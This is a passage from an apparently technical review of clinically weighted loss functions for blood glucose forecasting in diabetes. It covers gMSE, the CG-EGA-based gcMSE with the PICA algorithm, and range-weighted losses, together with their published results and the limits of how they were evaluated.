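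Del Favero and colleagues also report that gMSE has no local minima where an optimiser could settle before reaching the lowest point. This is because gMSE is bowl-shaped as a function of the forecast. The guarantee holds for simple models whose forecasts are weighted sums of their inputs, but not for neural networks, whose forecasts depend on their weights in a much more complicated way. Neural networks lack this guarantee under squared error too.

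Finally, the cap of 2.5 prevents one rare low from dominating a batch, but it also limits how much the loss can emphasise lows. The 12 adults in Zhu and colleagues' study spent 2.9 percent of their time below 70 mg/dL and 33.7 percent above 180. If errors were equally large everywhere, and every error on a low or a high received the full penalty, lows would account for about 5 percent of gMSE and highs for about 49 percent. On data like these, a loss meant to emphasise hypoglycaemia may mostly emphasise hyperglycaemia.

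### Does training on it help?

Del Favero and colleagues first used three artificial experiments to show that gMSE responds to inaccuracy, imprecision and distortion in a forecast. They then compared two real prediction profiles. MSE ranked the clinically worse one higher, but gMSE ranked it lower. Models fitted by minimising gMSE were also more accurate in hypoglycaemia and hyperglycaemia than models fitted with MSE, as intended, since gMSE gives extra weight to errors in those ranges.

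Prendin ran a more demanding test in *Prediction of blood glucose concentrations and hypoglycemic events in Type 1 Diabetes*, a doctoral thesis at the same university, Padova, supervised by Facchinetti and Del Favero. It judged the models by their alarms instead of by gMSE. Each forecast from these autoregressive models was a weighted combination of recent glucose readings, insulin doses, carbohydrates and past errors. For each of 11 people with type 1 diabetes, Prendin fitted the models to seven days of data, once with MSE and once with gMSE. The following seven days contained 42 episodes of hypoglycaemia. An alarm sounded when the forecast fell below 70, and counted as correct if an episode began 5 to 60 minutes later.

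| Horizon | Loss | Episodes caught (%) | Alarms that were correct (%) | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | MSE | 95 | 43 | 0.77 |
| 30 min | gMSE | 100 | 44 | 0.77 |
| 45 min | MSE | 83 | 37 | 0.86 |
| 45 min | gMSE | 98 | 45 | 0.73 |
| 60 min | MSE | 76 | 36 | 0.82 |
| 60 min | gMSE | 90 | 42 | 0.75 |

The gain is two episodes at 30 minutes. At 45 and 60 minutes it is about six, with fewer false alarms. This is more encouraging than a higher catch rate alone, because lowering every forecast would also catch more lows but would normally cause more false alarms. The advantage also appeared under a more elaborate alarm rule that used all forecasts up to an hour ahead and their uncertainty. When this rule was tuned to balance missed episodes against false alarms, the gMSE models caught 88 percent of episodes with 0.29 false alarms a day, while the MSE models caught 76 percent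 with 0.33.

This is the best evidence for gMSE as a loss, but it is small. Prendin's significance tests compared a system with both the new loss and the new alarm rule against the conventional one, so they don't establish how much the loss contributed. They found fewer false alarms and no significant difference in episodes caught. Still, the approach has attracted commercial interest. A patent application, *Prediction Funnel for Generation of Hypo- and Hyper Glycemic Alerts* (2023), combines gMSE training with the same kind of alarm rule.

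Martinsson, Schliep and colleagues hypothesised in *Automatic blood glucose prediction with confidence using recurrent neural networks* that physiologically motivated losses improve predictions. They trained an LSTM with gMSE as the loss on OhioT1DM data from six people and, "to our surprise", saw no improvement. The 2019 journal version, *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, reports the same outcome for a revised network. Neither paper gives the numbers or names the score that failed to improve.

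The missing score matters because, if it was RMSE, no improvement would be expected. A network trained on gMSE gives up some average accuracy to predict lows and highs better. In the journal version, Martinsson and colleagues also chose the network's size and input length by RMSE, which favours settings suited to ordinary squared error. They caution that their result doesn't rule out that such losses can work, and suggest a wider search over settings and training methods.

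They also point to the rarity of extreme values as a possible cause. Batches without any lows probably don't explain it, at least in the journal version, which used batches of 1,024. If 3 percent of values were lows, each batch would contain about 30. The limited size of the penalty seems to me a more plausible explanation for a weak effect on lows, but nobody outside the team can check this without the results.

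### Evolving formulas with gMSE

Contreras and colleagues used gMSE as the fitness function in grammatical evolution, a method that searches for formulas without needing gradients. A grammar defines which formulas are allowed, here combinations of past glucose, absorbed carbohydrate, active insulin and a daily rhythm. The software starts with random formulas, scores each one with the fitness function, and recombines and mutates the better ones. The study used a population of 50 formulas and ran for 2,000 generations.

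They did this for 100 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, a mathematical model of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept in place of some preclinical trials. Each patient had 14 days of data, 10 of them for training. Each also had separate formulas for the night and for the hours around breakfast, lunch and dinner. The test forecasts for two hours ahead had an average RMSE of 21.0 mg/dL and a gRMSE of 23.3, and 98.3 percent of them were in Clarke zones A and B.

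Nearly all of the 1.7 percent outside those zones were in zone D (missed lows and highs). These errors remained even though gMSE penalises them most. The penalty may have reduced them, but the paper reports no formulas evolved with plain MSE for comparison. Contreras and colleagues conclude that their results confirm the value of a glucose-specific cost function, but without that comparison the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the grammar, the simulator or the division of the day.

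Evolution also made less use of the formula's smooth design than gradient training would, because it only needs a ranking of candidates. Smoothness is helpful but not required, so the researchers could have tried a direct count of predictions in the Clarke zones as the fitness function.

### When the loss is also the ranking score

A model trained on gMSE has an advantage over its rivals when gMSE also ranks them. The same two-outcome history shows how this can happen without any difference in what the models have learned:

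| Trained on | Forecast | RMSE | gRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 92 | 16.0 | 23.5 |
| gMSE | 85 | 17.5 | 22.0 |

Each forecaster does better on the score it was trained on. But both have learned the odds perfectly, and for this history a developer could turn one forecast into the other by subtracting 7. A gRMSE ranking would favour the gMSE model even though its forecast contains no better information about whether a low is coming.

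Training a model on the ranking formula is legitimate, and if gMSE were exactly what patients needed, the lower gRMSE would be a real improvement. But when models are trained on different losses, their ranking partly reflects which of them were trained on the ranking formula. Retraining every rival on gMSE, or correcting each rival's forecasts for gMSE on separate data before scoring them, would make the comparison fairer. Researchers would still need a measure outside the formula to find out whether the loss helps patients, so Prendin's alarm counts are more informative than a lower gRMSE would have been.

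Zhu and colleagues used gRMSE only for evaluation. They trained their recurrent network on a likelihood loss, which rewards giving high probability to the outcomes that occur, so the network had no built-in advantage on gRMSE. At 60 minutes, its RMSE was 5.1 percent lower than that of the most numerically accurate baseline (35.3 mg/dL compared with 37.2) and its gRMSE was 5.7 percent lower (46.3 compared with 49.0), so the clinical weighting barely changed the comparison.

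Among the baselines, a neural network had the best gRMSE, but a simpler statistical model was best at detecting lows and a physiological model was best at detecting highs. A score that puts extra weight on missed lows can still favour a forecaster that is worse at warning of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the machine-learning baselines did worse at detecting events because they had been trained only to predict glucose values.

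### Who decides how much a missed low counts

The eight constants are judgements, like the Clarke grid that inspired them. Patient outcomes were not used to set the weight of 2.5 for a missed low, the weight of 2 for a missed high, or the 100 mg/dL range over which the penalty for highs rises to full strength.

Other reasonable measures rank errors quite differently from gMSE. On the transformed glucose scale in the Columbia study, mistaking 40 mg/dL for 65 is a larger error than mistaking 250 for 350. Under gMSE, the first error scores about 1,560 and the second 10,000. Squaring makes large errors at high glucose add heavily to the score, and the penalty does little to offset this. Because the penalty multiplies the squared error, even its maximum of 2.5 has the same effect as making the original error only 1.58 times as large.

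A developer could raise α_L, but that also means choosing how many false alarms to accept. For the forecast to fall to 70 mg/dL when there is a one-in-five chance of 60 mg/dL, the penalty on that low would have to be 12 instead of 2.45. An alarm set just above 70 mg/dL would then catch every such low, but four out of five of its warnings would be false.

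## Training on the continuous glucose error grid

gMSE grades each forecast separately, so forecasts that jump up and down around the true curve can score as well as forecasts that run smoothly alongside it. Someone watching the jumpy forecasts might see glucose apparently rising at one moment and falling five minutes later. De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Prediction-Coherent LSTM-based Recurrent Neural Network for Safer Glucose Predictions in Diabetic People*, warn that this could lead people to take the wrong action. They propose a loss that also penalises errors in the predicted change.

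The same researchers took the idea further in *Integration of Clinical Criteria into the Training of Deep Models* (2020), which builds the zones of a published clinical score, the continuous glucose error grid analysis (CG-EGA), into the loss of a neural network. They also trained one version with no incentive to be more accurate than the grid requires, which shows the effect of optimising the score alone.

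### How the CG-EGA grades a forecast

Kovatchev, Clarke and two colleagues proposed the CG-EGA in 2004 to assess continuous sensors, which show a trend as well as a value. It combines two grids. The point grid compares the predicted value with the true one, using Clarke's zones A to E. The rate grid compares the predicted change per minute with the true change. For a forecaster, the predicted change is the difference between two consecutive forecasts, divided by the minutes between them.

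The inventors' patent, *Method, system and computer program product for evaluating the accuracy*, gives exact borders for both grids. When glucose changes by more than 1 mg/dL per minute, some borders of the point grid move outwards by 10 or 20 mg/dL to allow for a sensor that lags about seven minutes behind the blood. The table gives one example for each zone of the rate grid, with rates in mg/dL per minute.

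| Zone | Meaning | True change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accurate | −1 | −1.5 |
| B | Wrong, but harmless | 0 | +1.5 |
| C | Predicts a rapid change when glucose is steady | 0 | +2.5 |
| D | Misses a rapid change | −2.5 | 0 |
| E | Predicts the opposite direction | −2 | +1.5 |

The CG-EGA then sorts forecasts into accurate predictions, benign errors and erroneous predictions, which are dangerous. In the version that De Bois and colleagues use, an accurate prediction must fall in zone A or B of both grids. A forecast in zone C, D or E of the point grid is erroneous whatever its zone on the rate grid.

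If the predicted value is acceptable but the predicted rate is not, the class depends on the true glucose level. When glucose is low, missing a rapid fall is erroneous, because glucose is about to drop much further. Predicting a fall when low glucose is rising is benign, since it wouldn't prompt a dangerous treatment. In the normal range, missing a rapid change is benign, but predicting the opposite direction is erroneous.

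The patent's rule for the point grid is stricter, because only zone A counts as accurate and a forecast in zone B is at best a benign error. This difference matters when the score is used as a loss. A forecast of 65 for a true value of 100 is in zone B, so De Bois and colleagues' version counts this false warning of a low as accurate if the predicted change is about right.

### Adding the predicted change to the loss

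The first step towards a trainable CG-EGA is the coherent mean squared error (cMSE), which is the average over all examples of

(ŷ − y)² + c × (Δŷ − Δy)²

Here Δy and Δŷ are the true and predicted changes per minute, and the coherence factor c sets the weight given to errors in the predicted change. When c is zero, cMSE is ordinary MSE.

Suppose glucose will be 100 mg/dL in 25 minutes and 95 in 30 minutes. One forecaster predicts 110 and 105, and another predicts 90 and 105. Both miss the 30-minute value by 10, so both have a squared error of 100. The first predicts the change correctly, so its cMSE is also 100. The second predicts a rise of 3 mg/dL per minute instead of a fall of 1, so with c = 2 its cMSE is 132.

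The first forecaster incurs no extra penalty for being 10 mg/dL too high throughout. A network can therefore reduce the new term without getting closer to the true value, which is a weakness when the true value is low.

cMSE also creates a practical problem for mini-batch training. An ordinary network makes one forecast per example, so the two forecasts needed to compute a change belong to different examples, and random shuffling usually puts them in different batches. De Bois and colleagues solved this by giving the network two outputs. An LSTM can produce a forecast after the second-last step of its input as well as after the last one. With five-minute steps and a 30-minute horizon, the outputs are forecasts for 25 and 30 minutes from now. Each example then contains everything needed to compute its own loss, and the batch gradient stays unbiased.

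### Adding the zones

The second step is the coherent mean squared glycemic error (gcMSE), which multiplies each term by a weight that depends on its zone:

P × (ŷ − y)² + c × R × (Δŷ − Δy)²

Giving every zone of both grids its own weight would require developers to tune more than a dozen settings. De Bois and colleagues reduced these to three: the coherence factor c and two weights for the point grid.

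- P equals p_ab, the accuracy weight, if the forecast is in zone A or B of the point grid.
- P equals p_hypo if glucose is low and the forecast is so high that it falls in zone D or E.
- P is 1 everywhere else.
- R is 0 in zones A and B of the rate grid, where the predicted change is already good enough, and 1 elsewhere.

In the basic version of gcMSE, p_ab is 1 and p_hypo is 10. The value of c is 2 for the type 1 data and 8 for the type 2 data, because squared errors in the predicted change were about four times larger in the type 1 data.

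Unlike the penalty in gMSE, these weights are constant within each zone and jump at the borders. Within a zone, the weight multiplies the slope of the squared error. When glucose is steady at 60 mg/dL, zone A ends at a forecast of 72. The loss has a slope of 22 at a forecast of 71 and a slope of 260 at a forecast of 73, which is in zone D. At the border, the loss jumps from 144 to 1,440, but the gradient doesn't include this jump because it reflects only the slope on the forecast's side of the border.

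This can stop training in the wrong place. After the earlier history, glucose ends up at 100 four times in five and otherwise at 60. Ignoring the change term, gradient descent on gcMSE with p_hypo at 5 would lower the forecast from 92, the squared-error answer, to 78 and stop there because the slope is zero. The average loss at 78 is 711, but a forecast of 72 would lower it to 656. With p_hypo at 10, the slopes on both sides of the border push the forecast towards 72, so training ends up in the right place. An alarm set at 70 would still not sound in either case.

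Setting p_ab to 0 has a stronger effect, because it gives every accurate prediction a loss and slope of zero. On the type 1 data, 80 percent of the predictions from the standard network, trained on MSE, were already accurate. At that rate, about 40 of the 50 examples in a batch would have no influence on the weights. The loss on those forecasts would stay at zero whether they improved or got worse, as long as they remained in the acceptable zones.

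### The PICA algorithm

Developers who use gcMSE have to decide how much accuracy to give up. De Bois and colleagues propose making this decision with an algorithm called progressive improvement of clinical acceptability (PICA). It looks for the most accurate network that meets a clinical criterion set in advance, such as at least 95 percent accurate predictions.

1. Train a network on MSE and lightly smooth its forecasts.
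2. If it fails the criterion, fine-tune it on gcMSE with p_ab at 1, smooth the new forecasts and test again.
3. If that network also fails, return to the original MSE network and fine-tune it with p_ab at 0.9. Continue with 0.81, 0.73 and so on, multiplying by 0.9 each time.
4. Stop when a network meets the criterion, or give up when its MASE on the validation data passes 1, making it worse than persistence.

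Each round fine-tunes the original network because fine-tuning the previous round's network tended to get stuck in a poor solution. Fine-tuning takes much less time than training from scratch.

No standard clinical criterion existed for glucose forecasts, so the researchers let PICA run until MASE reached its limit. This took about 12 rounds on average for people with type 1 diabetes and 25 for those with type 2, by which point the accuracy weight had fallen to roughly 0.3 and 0.08 respectively. The published PICA results therefore show the most the method could gain on the CG-EGA before the MASE limit stopped it. A developer with a modest clinical criterion would stop much earlier.

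### Results for type 1 diabetes

The type 1 data came from six people in OhioT1DM, and the last ten days of each record were held back for testing. Each network was an LSTM trained for one person. It took three hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data as input and predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead. The table gives averages over the six people. The two right-hand columns show the percentage of accurate predictions, overall and when glucose was low.

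| Training | RMSE (mg/dL) | MASE | Accurate, overall | Accurate, lows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 20.5 | 0.86 | 80.0 | 38.4 |
| cMSE | 21.5 | 0.93 | 87.5 | 25.3 |
| gcMSE | 21.7 | 0.92 | 87.0 | 53.7 |
| gcMSE with PICA | 23.5 | 1.01 | 88.7 | 61.3 |
| gcMSE, accuracy weight 0 | 47.7 | 2.37 | 90.5 | 91.2 |

The network with an accuracy weight of zero has the best CG-EGA results in the table, but its RMSE is 47.7 mg/dL and its mean absolute error is more than twice that of persistence. De Bois and colleagues say such a model is far too inaccurate to be useful, so PICA always keeps the weight above zero.

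The grid's wide zones help to explain how a forecaster this inaccurate can score so well. Under the patent's zone borders, a constant forecast of 71 mg/dL would fall in zone A or B of the point grid for any true value from 60 to 239 mg/dL, and in zone A or B of the rate grid whenever glucose was changing by no more than 2 mg/dL per minute. The actual network was less crude, since only 3.4 percent of its forecasts at high glucose were erroneous. But over most of the range, its loss did not reward distinguishing values as far apart as 100 and 150 mg/dL.

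cMSE and gcMSE have almost the same overall score and almost the same RMSE, yet gcMSE makes more than twice as many accurate predictions when glucose is low. Lows are too rare to have much effect on the overall rate. The patent's own formula for an overall score gives them a weight of only 7 percent, based on how often they appeared in 600,000 home meter readings. A developer who chose between these losses by the overall rate would narrowly prefer cMSE, which made erroneous predictions for 71 percent of lows.

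*GLYFE* (2020), an earlier benchmark by De Bois and colleagues, tested persistence on the same six people. Persistence had an RMSE of 28.3 mg/dL, much worse than the standard network's, yet it made accurate predictions for 39 percent of lows (against 38 percent for the standard network), 90 percent of normal values (against 84) and 84 percent of highs (against 77). These figures imply an overall rate of roughly 87 percent, about the same as for cMSE and gcMSE. Persistence therefore matches most of the overall gain from the new losses, even though it gives no advance warning. Only gcMSE's gain on lows clearly exceeds what persistence achieved.

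### Results for type 2 diabetes

De Bois and colleagues collected the type 2 data, known as IDIAB, from six people in France. The sensor recorded glucose every 15 minutes, and the test period was five days per person.

| Training | RMSE (mg/dL) | MASE | Accurate, overall | Accurate, lows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 19.9 | 0.85 | 92.2 | 40.9 |
| cMSE | 21.9 | 0.96 | 94.0 | 34.6 |
| gcMSE | 21.2 | 0.91 | 94.0 | 64.8 |
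| gcMSE with PICA | 24.0 | 1.03 | 95.0 | 68.5 |
| gcMSE, accuracy weight 0 | 40.7 | 1.91 | 95.3 | 88.0 |

cMSE again raised the overall score while making forecasts of lows worse. The overall share of erroneous predictions stayed at 2.8 percent, so the gain came entirely from turning benign errors into accurate predictions. Among lows, erroneous predictions rose from 59 to 65 percent.

gcMSE reversed this, but a network wasn't necessary to get a similar result. Support vector regression, an older machine-learning method that the researchers included for comparison, made accurate predictions for 69.4 percent of lows without any clinical weighting. That is slightly better than PICA, and its RMSE was 20.3 compared with 24.0. With six people, the difference between 69.4 and 68.5 percent means little, especially as the rate for lows varied by around 30 percentage points from person to person.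 But it weakens the case that forecasting lows well requires a clinical loss.

One hypothetical set of criteria required at least 90 percent accurate predictions and at most 5 percent erroneous ones. PICA found a network that met them for all six people with type 2 diabetes, but for only three of the six with type 1. When the thresholds were 95 and 3 percent, it found one for four people with type 2 and none with type 1.

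De Bois and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the measuring equipment. The type 2 sensor produced a less noisy signal, and they graded its forecasts every 15 minutes instead of every five. A jump of 12 mg/dL between forecasts is a rate of 2.4 mg/dL per minute over five minutes, but only 0.8 over 15. A regulator who set one threshold for every device would therefore partly be testing how often each device reports.

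### Why smoothing raises the score

Suppose glucose is steady at 120 mg/dL and consecutive forecasts, five minutes apart, are 126 and 114. Both are within 5 percent of the true value, but together they imply a fall of 2.4 mg/dL per minute, so the second forecast is in zone C of the rate grid and counts as a benign error. Averaging the forecasts removes the error. Smoothing carries little risk on the rate grid, because even a flat forecast passes unless glucose is changing by more than 2 mg/dL per minute (10 mg/dL in five minutes). On MetaboNet-Bench the typical five-minute change is about 5.7 mg/dL, so most changes are well within that limit.

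Smoothing delays the forecasts. If glucose is falling steadily by 2 mg/dL per minute, an average of the last three forecasts is five minutes behind and 10 mg/dL higher than the latest forecast. PICA smooths less, combining 85 percent of the new forecast with 15 percent of the previous smoothed one, so its result would be only about 2 mg/dL higher than the latest forecast.

In their earlier paper, De Bois and colleagues tested smoothing directly on 11 people from the two datasets. Averaging the last three forecasts of a standard LSTM raised its accurate predictions from 83.0 to 87.5 percent. Training with cMSE instead raised them to 87.6 percent, so the new loss did barely better on the CG-EGA than a simple average. But it raised the RMSE less, to 20.3 compared with 21.2 for the smoothed forecasts.

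In the later study, the gentler smoothing raised the standard network's share of accurate predictions on the type 1 data from 80.0 to 82.1 percent without increasing its RMSE. Among lows, however, the share fell from 38.4 to 37.3 percent. De Bois and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing doesn't help with lows, where most errors are in the predicted value rather than the predicted change.

A higher score from smoothing can reflect a real improvement. Jumpy forecasts could mislead people, and hospital insulin rules such as the one in the Columbia study depend on how fast glucose is changing. But the CG-EGA can't distinguish a forecast that is smooth because it follows glucose closely from one that is smooth because it barely responds. One forecaster in *GLYFE* used only the time of day, so it predicted a similar curve every day regardless of the sensor readings. Its RMSE was 57.3 mg/dL and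 it made no accurate predictions for lows, but its 94.5 percent accuracy in the normal range was the highest of the nine forecasters.

Independent researchers have since run into the same problem. In *Predicting Blood Glucose Levels with Organic Neuromorphic Micro‐Networks*, Kurt, Krauhausen and colleagues (2024) aimed for a network small enough for an implant and tested networks with as few as 11 parameters on OhioT1DM. Networks given two glucose readings 10 to 30 minutes apart produced smoother forecasts and fewer erroneous predictions than a network given a full three-hour history, but their RMSE was higher and their lag was longer.

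In one training run, a 31-parameter network couldn't produce high glucose values, so its forecasts flattened out at a ceiling. In the example Kurt and colleagues show, the flat stretch had fewer predictions rated erroneous under the CG-EGA than the same stretch in runs that followed glucose more closely. They conclude that the CG-EGA should never be the only measure of a forecaster. None of these networks had the CG-EGA in its loss, so unresponsive forecasts could already score better before anyone optimised for it.

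### Is PICA a usable compromise?

In response to the accuracy problem, De Bois and colleagues argue that developers don't have to accept the largest loss of accuracy, since PICA lowers accuracy gradually and stops before the network becomes useless. They add that most of the improvement comes in the first round, when the algorithm introduces gcMSE and smoothing.

The results support this up to a point. On the type 1 data, basic gcMSE raised the share of accurate predictions for lows from 38 to 54 percent while increasing RMSE by 6 percent. This is a much better trade-off than cMSE, smoothing or an accuracy weight of zero gave. The later rounds of PICA brought smaller gains and eliminated the remaining advantage over persistence. The algorithm kept MASE below 1 on the validation data, but on the test data MASE was 1.01 for type 1 and 1.03 for type 2. The researchers attribute this to the small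 datasets, in which one stretch of days may not represent another. A stricter limit, such as 0.95, would leave a margin for such differences.

MASE may make the PICA networks look worse than they were. On the type 1 data, they were clearly more accurate than persistence by two other measures. Their RMSE was 23.5 mg/dL, compared with 28.3 for persistence in *GLYFE*, and their average percentage error was 10.5 percent, compared with 13.5.

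The larger uncertainty is whether the gain on lows would help anyone. gcMSE multiplies the penalty for a missed low by ten but adds no penalty for a false warning, so a network can improve its score on lows partly by forecasting lower values in general. Prendin reported false alarms for gMSE, but De Bois and colleagues don't report how many their networks would cause. They also changed the treatment of lows and of small rate errors together, so it's unclear which change produced the gain. With only 12 people across two datasets, the size of the benefit is also uncertain.

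### Later work

The study's journal version, *Integration of clinical criteria into the training of deep models* (2021), appeared in *Smart Health*. Its abstract presents the method as a trade-off between accuracy and "medical requirements set by health authorities". PICA could serve that purpose, but the preprint tested it only on hypothetical requirements. An authority that adopted a CG-EGA threshold would need a separate limit for lows, because the cMSE results show that the overall rate can rise while forecasts of lows get worse.

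*ECG for laboratory values* (2026) also trained networks with a loss weighted by Clarke error-grid zone, but to estimate current glucose from recordings of the heart's electrical activity rather than to forecast it. This loss gave a mean absolute error of 48.4 mg/dL, the worst of the four losses compared, while training on absolute error gave 34.3 mg/dL. The comparison measures how much the clinical weighting reduced accuracy, but not whether it prevented dangerous errors.

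*FedGlu* (2024) and *Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2025) use simpler weights, based on glucose range instead of grid zone. A loss published in 2026 uses the CG-EGA again, weighting errors by their CG-EGA class.

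## Weighting errors by glucose range

The simplest clinical loss multiplies each error by a weight that depends only on the true glucose value. A developer might give errors a weight of 10 when true glucose is low and a weight of 1 otherwise. Unlike in gMSE, the weight is the same whether the forecast was too high or too low. This loss is now common. It needs no error grid or second forecast, so it takes only a line or two of code and works with any network.

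### What the weights make a model predict

Let w(y) be the weight for a true value y, and let Y stand for the uncertain glucose value that will follow a particular history. Under weighted squared error, training pushes the forecast ŷ towards the value that minimises

E[w(Y) × (ŷ − Y)²]

where E is the average over everything that can follow that history. The slope of this expression is 2 × E[w(Y) × (ŷ − Y)], and it is zero at

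ŷ = E[w(Y) × Y] / E[w(Y)]

This is a weighted mean. For the earlier history, with a one-in-five chance of 60 mg/dL and otherwise 100, a tenfold weight on lows gives

(0.2 × 10 × 60 + 0.8 × 100) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8) = 200 / 2.8 = 71.4

The weight moves the forecast from 92 to 71.4. An unweighted model would make the same forecast if the low followed that history five times in seven. Weighting lows by ten therefore changes the best forecast as much as including every low ten times in the training data.

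With absolute error, by contrast, the expected loss between 60 and 100 has a constant slope of w × p − (1 − p), where p is the chance of the low and w is its weight. The best forecast is therefore 100 when p is below 1/(1 + w) and jumps to 60 when p rises above it. For a weight of 10, that threshold is 9.1 percent.

| Weight on lows | Forecast, squared error | Forecast, absolute error | Chance of a low needed for a forecast under 70, squared error (%) | Same, absolute error (%) |
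|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 3 | 82.9 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 71.4 | 60 | 23 | 9 |
| 50 | 63.0 | 60 | 6 | 2 |

The forecasts in the table are for the one-in-five history, but the last column applies more generally. If values below 70 mg/dL have weight w and values above it have weight 1, the weighted median is below 70 exactly when the chance of a low exceeds 1/(1 + w), however the outcomes are spread. Someone who thinks a missed low is ten times as bad as a false alarm should want a warning whenever that chance exceeds one in eleven, and with w = 10, an alarm set at 70 on these forecasts would give it. Under squared error, the threshold also depends on how far the possible values are from 70, so the same weight can produce different alarm behaviour after different histories.

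The weighting also makes the forecast less informative. With absolute error and a weight of 10, the forecast is 60 whether the chance of the low is 10 percent or 90 percent.

When all the likely outcomes of a glucose history are in the same range, the weights cancel. If a history leads equally often to 55 and 65 mg/dL, the weighted mean is 60 whatever the weight on lows. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, range weights would therefore change forecasts only for histories whose likely outcomes fall in more than one range. Real networks have limited data and capacity, so the weights also affect which errors training reduces first.

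Near the boundaries, the weights push forecasts out of the normal range. If 65 and 75 are equally likely, a tenfold weight on lows moves the squared-error forecast from 70 to 65.9. If 170 and 190 are equally likely, a weight of 2.4 on highs moves it from 180 to 184. The first shift may be useful for an alarm, but an insulin-dosing program that didn't correct for the second would give slightly too much insulin.

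### An early test on 225 people

Cichosz, Kronborg and colleagues (2021), in *Penalty weighted glucose prediction models could lead to better clinically usage*, trained two networks on the same data, one with ordinary MSE and one with errors weighted by glucose range. The weights were 10 for values below 70 mg/dL and 5 for values from 70 to 100. They used about 315,000 hours of CGM records from 225 people with type 1 diabetes in the American REPLACE-BG trial, and held back 30 percent of the participants for testing. The input was the last two hours of readings.

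The second tier weakens the effect of the first. In the running example, suppose the usual outcome is 95 mg/dL instead of 100. A tenfold weight on lows alone would reduce the forecast from its unweighted value of 88 to 70, but adding a weight of 5 on the 95 reduces it only to 83. The shift depends on the ratio between the weights of the competing outcomes, and here a low counts only twice as much as a value just above it.

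Cichosz and colleagues trained separate networks for six horizons from 10 to 60 minutes and compared them with simpler methods, including a straight line through the last 15 minutes of readings. The last column of the table gives the share of forecasts in the dangerous zones of the Parkes grid.

| Horizon | Method | RMSE (mg/dL) | MARD (%) | Zone A (%) | Zones C–E (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | Network, no weights | 20.7 | 10.6 | 88.7 | 0.58 |
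| 30 min | Network, weights | 21.6 | 10.3 | 87.2 | 0.28 |
| 30 min | Straight line | 22.2 | 10.8 | 87.5 | 0.39 |
| 60 min | Network, no weights | 34.6 | 18.6 | 71.1 | 3.54 |
| 60 min | Network, weights | 37.7 | 17.5 | 69.1 | 2.04 |
| 60 min | Straight line | 38.6 | 19.4 | 69.8 | 2.90 |

The weights halved the dangerous forecasts at 30 minutes and cut them by about 40 percent at 60 minutes. They also raised RMSE and lowered the share of forecasts in zone A at every horizon. This is expected from the weighted mean, because training reduces the errors that the loss penalises most, even when average accuracy falls as a result.

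MARD improved at most horizons while RMSE got worse. This can happen because MARD divides each error by the true value, so an error of 20 mg/dL counts as 33 percent at a true value of 60 mg/dL but only 10 percent at 200. MARD therefore gives more weight to errors at low glucose, and a network trained with similar weights should do well on it.

The straight line needed no training, yet it made fewer dangerous forecasts than the unweighted network, and it achieved almost two thirds of the weighted network's reduction at 30 minutes. Training on squared error pulls a network's forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes, whereas a straight line continues a fall without levelling off. Some of the benefit of the weights may therefore come from undoing that pull.

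Cichosz and colleagues set the weights on clinical grounds and say their results point towards better clinical performance, which is a fair reading. They don't report how many false warnings of lows the weights caused. REPLACE-BG also excluded people with a history of severe hypoglycaemia, who would gain most from better warnings.

### GLIMMER's three averages

*Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting* presents a training method called GLIMMER, which divides glucose at 70 and 180 mg/dL. In the latest version of the paper, from February 2026, the loss is

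w_hypo × (mean absolute error on lows) + (mean absolute error on normal values) + w_hyper × (mean absolute error on highs)

with w_hypo at about 3.3 and w_hyper at about 2.4. These look like mild weights, but the formula averages each range separately, and that multiplies their effect. An average over a small group gives each of its members a large share. If there are n₁ lows and n₂ normal values, each low has a weight of w_hypo/n₁ and each normal value a weight of 1/n₂, so one low counts for w_hypo × n₂/n₁ normal values.

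If 3 percent of values are low, 67 percent normal and 30 percent high, a low value has an effective weight of 3.3 × 67/3, or about 74, and a high value has a weight of about 5. Even with w_hypo at 1, a low value would have 22 times the weight of a normal one. Under absolute error, a weight of 74 brings the forecast below 70 whenever the chance of a low value is more than about 1.3 percent, compared with 23 percent for a weight of 3.3.

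Developers can reasonably choose to balance the ranges, since this stops the most common one from dominating. But a reader who sees "3.3" would not guess how strongly the printed formula favours lows. The same setting also gives each low more weight for a patient who has fewer of them. If lows made up 1 percent of values instead of 3, each would count about three times as much.

### Batches without lows

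Averaging by range creates another problem in mini-batch training, because the software can count only the examples in the current batch. GLIMMER used batches of 48. If 3 percent of the training windows are low and the software draws them independently, about 23 percent of batches (0.97⁴⁸) contain no lows. The average error on lows is then zero divided by zero, which most deep-learning software returns as "not a number". One such result can spread to every weight in the network.

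The paper doesn't specify what GLIMMER does with these batches. The obvious remedy is to leave out the term for any range that is missing. Training then runs normally, but on a slightly different loss. In a batch with at least one low, the average error on lows is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole dataset, and in a batch with none it contributes nothing. Over many batches, the term for lows shrinks by the share of batches that have no lows. With 3 percent lows, 30 percent highs and w_hypo at 3.3, the effective weight of a low relative to a normal value depends on the batch size:

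| Batch size | Batches with no lows (%) | Effective weight on a low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 61 | 28 |
| 48 | 23 | 57 |
| 256 | 0.04 | 74 |

Changing the batch size to speed up training would also change how much errors in hypoglycaemia influence the network, even if both weights stayed the same. The influence of a particular low also depends on chance. It receives the entire weight of 3.3 if it is the only low in its batch, but a third of that if the batch contains three lows.

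A simple alternative is to count the examples in each range once, over the whole training set, and give every example a fixed weight based on these counts. Each example's term then no longer depends on the other examples in its batch, so the batch gradient is unbiased at any batch size. The gradient is still noisy because lows are rare, so larger batches or controlled sampling remain useful.

Cichosz and colleagues largely avoided the problem. Their weights were fixed for each example, and their training algorithm, Levenberg–Marquardt, normally computes every update from the whole training set.

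### Choosing the weights

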